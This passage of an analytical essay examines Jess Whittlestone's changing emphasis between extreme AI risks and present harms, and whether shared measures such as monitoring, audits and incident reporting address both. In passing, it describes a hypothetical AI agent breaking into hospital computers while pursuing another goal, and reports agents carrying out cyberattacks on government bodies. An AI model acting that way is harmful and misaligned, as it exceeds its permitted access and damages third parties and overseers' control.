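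A better case was their recommendation that Britain keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons and persuade other countries to do the same. Early-warning and launch systems have a history of near misses, and an error by even a simple automated system there could kill millions. They also objected to the Ministry of Defence's definition of an autonomous weapon, which required something close to human-level understanding. No weapon then in development would have met it. A government that worries about autonomy only in near-human machines will overlook the weapons that people are actually building.

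They also proposed monitoring progress in AI, bringing technical experts into government and testing systems for flaws throughout their use. They estimated that these three measures would cost £2.3 million a year in total. Ord and colleagues presented measures like these as cheap insurance, which seems reasonable at that price.

In the chapter, the three also complained that British policymakers often talked about bias, transparency and accountability but spent very little on the full range of dangers that worried AI safety researchers. In 2021, then, the three thought extreme risks were the neglected side, which is useful for judging Whittlestone's later remarks.

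CLTR announced Whittlestone's appointment that December. In the announcement, she welcomed "a real opportunity to shape policy related to extreme risks" and singled out the responsible development of AI.

GovAI's profile of Whittlestone features two 2023 papers that she co-wrote in the new job. *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* notes that current methods tend to produce general-purpose AI with harmful as well as useful abilities, and that further progress could lead to abilities that pose extreme risks. It proposes that developers test whether a model has dangerous abilities and whether it tends to use them. *Frontier AI Regulation* uses "frontier AI" to mean highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. It proposes safety standards for these models, duties to report to government, and ways to make companies comply.

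Both papers had many authors. CSER lists 21 for *Model Evaluation*, including Christiano and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. Whittlestone was willing to sign both papers, but they are weak evidence of how she would rank these dangers against others. The same is true of the August 2023 briefing on AI risk for the UK government, which she co-wrote (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023).

### The balance of attention in 2023 and after

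In September 2023, two months before the Bletchley summit, Whittlestone told TIME that she had mostly focused on the more extreme risks, but was now seeing them get much more attention and was "almost worrying that that's gone too far". She thought British policy was now neglecting the more diffuse problems, and she named inequality, disinformation, the effect on democracy and the concentration of power.

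Whittlestone qualified the remark with "almost", was talking about the focus of one country's policy debate, and did not say that extreme risks had become less likely or less important. Still, the remark reverses the 2021 complaint, when she and her co-authors thought that extreme risks were the ones being neglected. The simplest explanation is that her view of what deserved attention stayed roughly the same while the government's attention shifted.

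In February 2024, after the government had updated its plans for regulating AI, Whittlestone and two CLTR colleagues, Shaffer Shane and Robinson, returned to the question of priorities in *The UK is heading in the right direction on AI regulation*. They were content to leave most uses of AI to existing regulators, each in its own field, but wanted new, binding law for highly capable general-purpose systems. They wanted the government to start on that law at once, without waiting for perfect information. Whittlestone was then spending one day a week as an expert adviser to the department responsible, which makes her public criticism of its pace more notable.

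This division of labour gives extreme risks priority in new legislation. Whittlestone and colleagues were still concerned about power, and asked how the government would stop rules for frontier AI from entrenching a few large companies. They acknowledged a trade-off between preventing serious misuse and keeping the market open, but did not say how to settle it. As of February 2024, Whittlestone's signed position was that the most capable models needed new law soonest, and that ministers had to watch how that law affected the distribution of power.

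CLTR has since described its subject more broadly. By March 2026, its page, as copied by Longterm Wiki, listed power concentration and threats to democracy among the extreme risks from AI. In the TIME interview, Whittlestone had grouped both with the diffuse harms, which she contrasted with the risks she mostly worked on. The page is her employer's statement rather than her own, but it shows how easily the same problem can be classified differently.

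### A change of view or a change of emphasis

One can reasonably argue that Whittlestone changed her mind. In 2019 she and her co-authors left advanced AI to other groups. Four years later she worked for an organisation devoted to extreme risks, co-wrote papers on threats to public safety and said she had mostly worked on such risks. A critic from AI ethics could add that the reasons for caring about injustice had changed as well. By the survey's standard, inequality matters because it might last for centuries or make a catastrophe more likely. A defendant's wrongful year in prison, though a serious wrong, would not count as a long-term impact.

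The dates suggest that Whittlestone did not simply move from an ethics centre to a risk centre, since she told CSER that she had worked across both CFI and CSER since 2018. The centres' lists of her work also overlap in subject. CFI's profile, *Jess Whittlestone*, includes *Future Proof*, and CSER lists a paper on using AI ethically against Covid-19. Her 2020 paper with Prunkl already looked beyond present harms. In the interview, she called existential risk one good cause among many, which does not quite fit the critic's point. The survey's hundred-year standard defines the subject of that one paper, and its authors never claim that shorter-lived wrongs matter less.

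Job titles are weak evidence of a change of view. A think tank on extreme risks hires people to write about them, so its publications reflect its remit as well as its staff's beliefs. Whittlestone's own remarks are fewer but fairly consistent. She took extreme risks seriously, doubted that superintelligence was the only route to them, and worried about whichever problems officials were neglecting. Her turn toward extreme risks is therefore better explained by a change of emphasis than by a change of view.

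Her preferred remedies did change. In 2019 she and her co-authors wanted citizens to deliberate over hard trade-offs, and in 2021 she still wanted people from all of society to help imagine the future of AI. The 2024 post is about binding duties for a small number of companies. The closest it comes to public participation is a meeting CLTR helped arrange between the technology secretary and experts from universities and civil society. Consulting experts may be a sensible way to write a law quickly, but it is much narrower than asking the public what kind of future it wants.

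## The claim that present harms and catastrophic risks share governance solutions

The victims of today's AI would lose very little from Whittlestone's change of emphasis if the measures she wants against catastrophe also protected them. In her 2023 interview with TIME, she suggested that these measures often would. She accepted that there are sometimes trade-offs between present harms and extreme risks, but thought the two also had many solutions in common, such as "oversight and accountability and more scrutiny of tech companies".

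She was particularly unhappy with voluntary commitments. That July, the White House had persuaded AI companies to promise responsible development. Whittlestone considered this a good start, but wanted the coming summit at Bletchley to move beyond "pinky promises from companies". Both communities might agree, because a company can drop a promise to test for racial bias as easily as a promise to test for dangerous abilities, and will be tempted to drop either when a competitor is about to release a product first.

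### The argument in premises

The interview contains only a few sentences on the subject. The following is a reconstruction of the argument from those remarks and from work that Whittlestone co-wrote:

1. Present harms and catastrophic risks come largely from the same AI systems, which the same companies build under the same incentives.
2. Governments lack the same things for dealing with both: information about AI, standards to judge it by, and the power to enforce them.
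3. Measures that supply these things reduce both kinds of harm.
4. People can therefore support such measures without agreeing on which kind of harm matters more.

The conclusion is fairly modest. It isn't a claim that the two kinds of harm deserve equal funding, or that shared measures would be enough to deal with either.

### Whether the harms have the same source

General-purpose models are the best evidence that present harms and catastrophic risks share governance solutions. An employer can use a model to screen job applicants while a criminal uses the same model to write malicious code, and a developer that rushes its testing is likely to miss both the unfair screening and the potential for misuse. But a court or welfare office may use a small statistical model that a contractor built years ago. Such a model can lead to unfair decisions about thousands of people but could not cause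 a catastrophe, and rules for frontier developers would not cover it.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) proposes that the social and political harms of existing AI could make other existential risks worse, another connection much like the one in Clarke and Whittlestone's survey. But the paper describes itself as a first step and leaves the likelihoods for others to estimate. It also supports a different claim from the first premise, since one harm can worsen another without the two having a common source.

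The premise is therefore roughly true of general-purpose models but often false of older, narrower software, including the sentencing algorithms that first made many people worry about AI.

### What governments need to know

Whittlestone made her most detailed case about information in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), written with Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic. They proposed that governments measure AI continuously, much as they already measure inflation and traffic.

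Whittlestone and Clark's main worked example was a present harm. In 2018 a project called Gender Shades found that commercial face-analysis systems performed unevenly for people of different genders and skin types, and IBM updated its system in response. A year later, the US standards agency NIST tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found significant disparities between groups. These audits were occasional, but companies keep changing their products, so a system that passes one test may fail a later one. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to repeat such tests constantly. Officials would then know which products broke the rules, and could publish rankings to put pressure on the worst performers.

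The same monitoring could give early warning of larger dangers. Language models trained with more computing power have greater potential for both benefit and harm, so officials who tracked computing power could learn who was likely to build the most capable systems. They might also notice that AI for cyberattacks was improving quickly, and spend more on defence.

Whittlestone and Clark said in a footnote that they did not want governments to have privileged access to companies' internal work. They expected governments to rely on what an ordinary customer could find out, though elsewhere they allowed for confidential sharing about security threats. This is an important limit, because a customer can test a facial recognition product for bias but not a model that its developer has not released. *The Closing Window* (2026), which is about governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that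 officials need to know before anyone develops a catastrophically dangerous system. At a minimum, it calls for laws that require companies to report their models' capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware, and that protect employees who raise the alarm.

Governments lack information about both problems, but much of the information they need is different for each. Testing for bias mainly requires a product, suitable test data and records of how people use the product. Preventing a catastrophe also requires information from inside the laboratory. By 2023 Whittlestone had co-signed a proposal for developers to share details of computing power, test results and training data with government, which goes well beyond what customers can see.

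### The 2023 briefing and its measures

That proposal appeared in a briefing for British policymakers from CLTR and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Alan Turing Institute. Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023), in *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, grouped risks by the stage of an AI system's life at which they arise:

- During design, training and testing, developers may misuse personal data, leave models open to theft, consume a lot of energy or produce a model with dangerous abilities.
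- During deployment and use, systems may cause accidents, or criminals may misuse them. A mistake that hardly matters in an online advert may be serious in a decision about welfare.
- During longer-term diffusion, AI may displace workers, entrench discrimination, damage public debate, destabilise relations between states or concentrate wealth and power.

This puts privacy next to misaligned AI and avoids the near-term and long-term labels that Whittlestone had criticised in 2020. Awkwardly, Janjeva and colleagues placed bias in the last stage, though they called it a source of harm today and traced much of it to training data. The measures they listed for that stage include watermarks for AI-generated content and screening of foreign investment, but no tests for bias, which readers have to look for under the earlier stages.

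The briefing set three policy goals: to make AI development and its effects more visible, to promote best practices, and to create incentives and enforce rules. It matched measures to each goal at each stage. Some would clearly help with both kinds of harm, but others would help with one at some cost to the other:

| Measure | Present harms | Extreme risks | How far it is shared |
|---|---|---|---|
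| Outside audits | Can find unfair treatment of some groups | Can find dangerous abilities before release | Same access, different tests |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | Encourage outsiders to find bias | Encourage outsiders to find ways round safeguards | Largely shared |
| Legal liability | Helps victims get compensation | Gives developers a reason for caution | Weaker for a catastrophe too big for any company to pay for |
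| Licensing of developers | Can stop some unethical uses early | Can control who trains the most capable models | Depends on which systems need a licence |
| Exemptions from competition law | May help large companies protect their position | Let competitors share safety knowledge | In tension |
| Public computing power | Reduces dependence on a few companies | May help more people build dangerous models | In tension without safeguards |

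Janjeva and colleagues recognised the danger in offering public computing power, and wanted restricted access and reviews of the resulting models. Their proposed exemption from competition law would cover only cooperation on safety. Such conditions reduce the tension, but someone has to enforce them. Openness raises a similar difficulty, because the public benefits when the results of a bias audit are published, but publishing exactly how a model could help make a weapon would help anyone trying to make one.

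It is easier to apply the same rules to present harms and catastrophic risks than to divide money between them. The briefing recommended more public research on reducing bias, protecting privacy and improving safety, without saying how to divide the funds. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* suggests that frontier AI may eventually need its own regulator. That regulator would compete for engineers with the bodies that oversee health, policing and employment. An engineer may be able to test both a frontier model and a hospital's diagnostic software, but time spent on one is not available for the other. The briefing expressly did not compare the sizes of different risks, so a minister cannot use it to decide which work should come first.

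### Incident reporting in two cases

Incident reporting is probably the best candidate for a shared measure. Two cases show how it could work.

In the first, a government department uses an algorithm to decide which benefit claims to investigate. Janjeva and colleagues mentioned a real one at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which estimated how likely a new Universal Credit claim was to be fraudulent or incorrect. Suppose, with invented figures, that the algorithm delays 6% of honest claims from one ethnic group and 2% from everyone else. A claimant knows only that a payment is late, so somebody has to compare thousands of decisions to find the pattern and report it to a central body. That body can then warn other departments with similar software, while the first department corrects the algorithm and pays what it owes.

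In the second, a company's AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) breaks into a hospital's computers while pursuing some other goal. The hospital may notice the intrusion without realising an AI was responsible. The developer has the records of what the agent did, so it has to report within hours, stop the agent and preserve the evidence. The central body warns other possible targets, and investigators work out whether the fault lay in the agent's training, its instructions or the access people gave it.

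In 2024 Shaffer Shane, then a policy manager at CLTR, proposed a British system for reporting AI incidents that could handle both present harms and catastrophic risks. According to Government Technology's *Government needs AI incident reporting system, says think tank*, he feared the government would miss incidents such as discrimination by highly capable models, misaligned agents and the wrongful withdrawal of benefits. Computing's *UK needs system to record AI misuse and mistakes, says thinktank* reported that a central hub could also give early warning of larger harms. The proposal is the clearest example in CLTR's work of one institution that serves both communities.

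A shared institution would still need different rules for the two cases. The benefits report depends on statistics gathered over months, and the department should normally publish it. The agent report is urgent, and may have to stay secret until other organisations have protected themselves. Shaffer Shane wanted the system to begin with the most urgent gap and expand later, so people would argue about priorities again as soon as officials had to choose that gap.

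Other designs are narrower. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) covers only frontier models that could threaten national security, so it would leave out the benefits algorithm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes incident reporting as promising for both safety and rights, but finds little guidance on how to divide responsibilities.

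Reporting can also do only so much about the worst risks. Aviation became safer partly because investigators could study one crash and prevent the next. Nobody could investigate human extinction afterwards, so with AI this works only if smaller failures come first and resemble the larger ones.

### Whether talk of catastrophe is a distraction

Even well-designed shared measures would be of little use if talk of catastrophe kept governments from acting on present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers one version of this objection, in which talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, and these distract from real harms. The paper doubts both steps, arguing that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment and may also have caused the worries about extinction, and that more investment doesn't necessarily mean less concern about harm.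 It accepts that technology executives could distract from current harms by resisting regulation and recommending self-regulation instead, a concern close to Whittlestone's complaint about pinky promises.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the effect on ordinary people. Between February and June 2024, Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

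In each experiment, three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, on either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. Only the third experiment measured all three.

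Headlines about existential risk raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not lower the rating for immediate harms, which rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and did not reliably change in the third. Participants also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the large number of tests, this drop narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The larger third experiment found no such drop. But it had no British participants, who made up half of the second sample, so the question is a little less settled for Britain than for the United States.

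Hoes and Gilardi concluded that they had no consistent evidence of distraction, a weaker claim than the one in their title. Hoes was also more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

The experiments' bigger limitation is that participants can rate both dangers highly, while a minister may have time for only one bill. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the experiments count against a simple effect on individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts them with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. Mittelstadt's criticism of the Bletchley summit also concerned such an agenda. The experiments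 support Whittlestone by suggesting that the public can worry about both problems, but they do not show that governments will act on both.

### Whether "oversight" means anything specific

Another objection comes from a complaint Whittlestone and her co-authors made in 2019, that everyone could support "the benefit of humanity" because it committed them to almost nothing. "Oversight" is open to the same complaint. One person might take it to mean a right for benefit claimants to see why they were refused, and another a government veto over training a new model, so they could sign the same statement but oppose each other's bills.

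Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas offered a partial reply in *Bridging the gap*. They recommended that people agree on policies without having to agree on the reasons for them when a problem is urgent and the underlying disagreement is unlikely to end soon. Their precedents included the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. For AI, they suggested limits on tools that let authorities shape people's behaviour and values. Someone worried about surveillance today could support these limits to protect people's autonomy, and a longtermist could do so to stop one generation from imposing its values on all later ones.

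They expected policymakers to listen more readily to a united community, and feared that open quarrels would make researchers look like competing interest groups. They linked cooperation among scientists to the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, and a public feud in 2003 to nanotechnology researchers' weaker influence on policy. They also cited a conference on genetic engineering. This historical evidence is suggestive at best, because the treaty had many other causes and three selected cases cannot show how often unity works.

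Stix and Maas's warning about vague agreements is more useful for Whittlestone's case. They said that such an agreement could discourage people from discussing their differences without producing any action. A statement that developers should act responsibly only adds another principle, so an agreement would need to set a policy, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

By that standard, the phrase in TIME is too general, though it was an interview remark, not a policy proposal. Most of the briefing's measures are more specific. Incident reporting nearly meets the standard, but only once someone has decided who must report what, and to whom. Stix and Maas also admitted that these agreements are stopgaps and may break down when circumstances change. That seems especially likely here, because faster progress in AI would make a safety researcher want stricter controls on frontier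 models but give an ethics researcher no new reason to agree.

### The British argument over legislation

In July 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the government remained committed to AI legislation. PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high* (2025) still called for the bill more than a year later. CLTR tried to influence the bill's contents that September with a report by Shaffer Shane, by then its director of AI policy, on preparing for AI emergencies.

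The report's 34 proposals included letting ministers make AI companies hand over information and restrict public access to their models in an emergency, requiring companies to report serious security incidents, and having officials hold regular exercises. TIME summarised the approach as leaving the models alone and preparing for their consequences. Shaffer Shane told the magazine that this meant accepting "more dangerous models more widely deployed than you would ideally want". But Nathan Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a summary on the website of the law firm Burges Salmon, shows that the report also proposed that companies manage known threats in advance, so TIME overstated the contrast.

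Whittlestone appears to share the report's general approach, though the report is not direct evidence of her views. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* quotes her and Shaffer Shane as accepting that AI models "could be widely proliferated within a few years" and as wanting measures to anticipate, prevent, prepare and respond, which are also the report's four objectives.

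By autumn 2026 the emergencies had become less hypothetical. Breese described reports that agents from American AI companies had carried out cyberattacks on government bodies in Australia, Canada and the United States. A lawyer told her that Britain still had no law written specifically for frontier models. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, claimed that Britain had already in effect banned superintelligence, partly because training a frontier model there would breach copyright. The lawyer thought this was overstated, because copyright holders normally enforce their rights by suing, and a developer who buys the licences can train lawfully.

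Some campaigners wanted an explicit ban on superintelligent AI. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would prohibit its development and use, and the law firm Pinsent Masons noted that offenders could face large fines or prison. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government would not support the bill but was considering narrower measures on national security.

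Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, held the companies that develop and deploy the agents responsible for the agent attacks. He told Breese that they were "the only actors that could have changed the outcome". That may be a slight overstatement, because a victim can sometimes improve its own security. But the principle works for both communities, since neither an AI agent nor a benefits algorithm can pay damages. The benefits case is harder in one respect, because a department may buy its software from a contractor and each may blame the other, whereas the developer of the agents was also deploying them.

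The two camps' demands therefore overlap most on legal responsibility for companies, outside scrutiny and a duty to report failures. They differ over a ban on superintelligence, which would not help a claimant whose payment is late. Emergency powers are also mainly a safety demand, because discrimination that builds up over years may never produce an emergency. If a government used these powers against its critics, they could add to the concentration of power that Whittlestone worries about. TechRound described one proposal for shutting down data centres under which operators could challenge an order in the High Court.

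Even the duty to report could favour one side. Shaffer Shane's 2024 proposal covered discrimination and wrongly withdrawn benefits as well as misaligned agents, but his 2025 report dealt with security incidents. A law based on the 2024 list would cover both the hospital break-in and the benefits algorithm. A law that used only the 2025 wording would probably leave out the benefits claimants until Parliament passed another bill.
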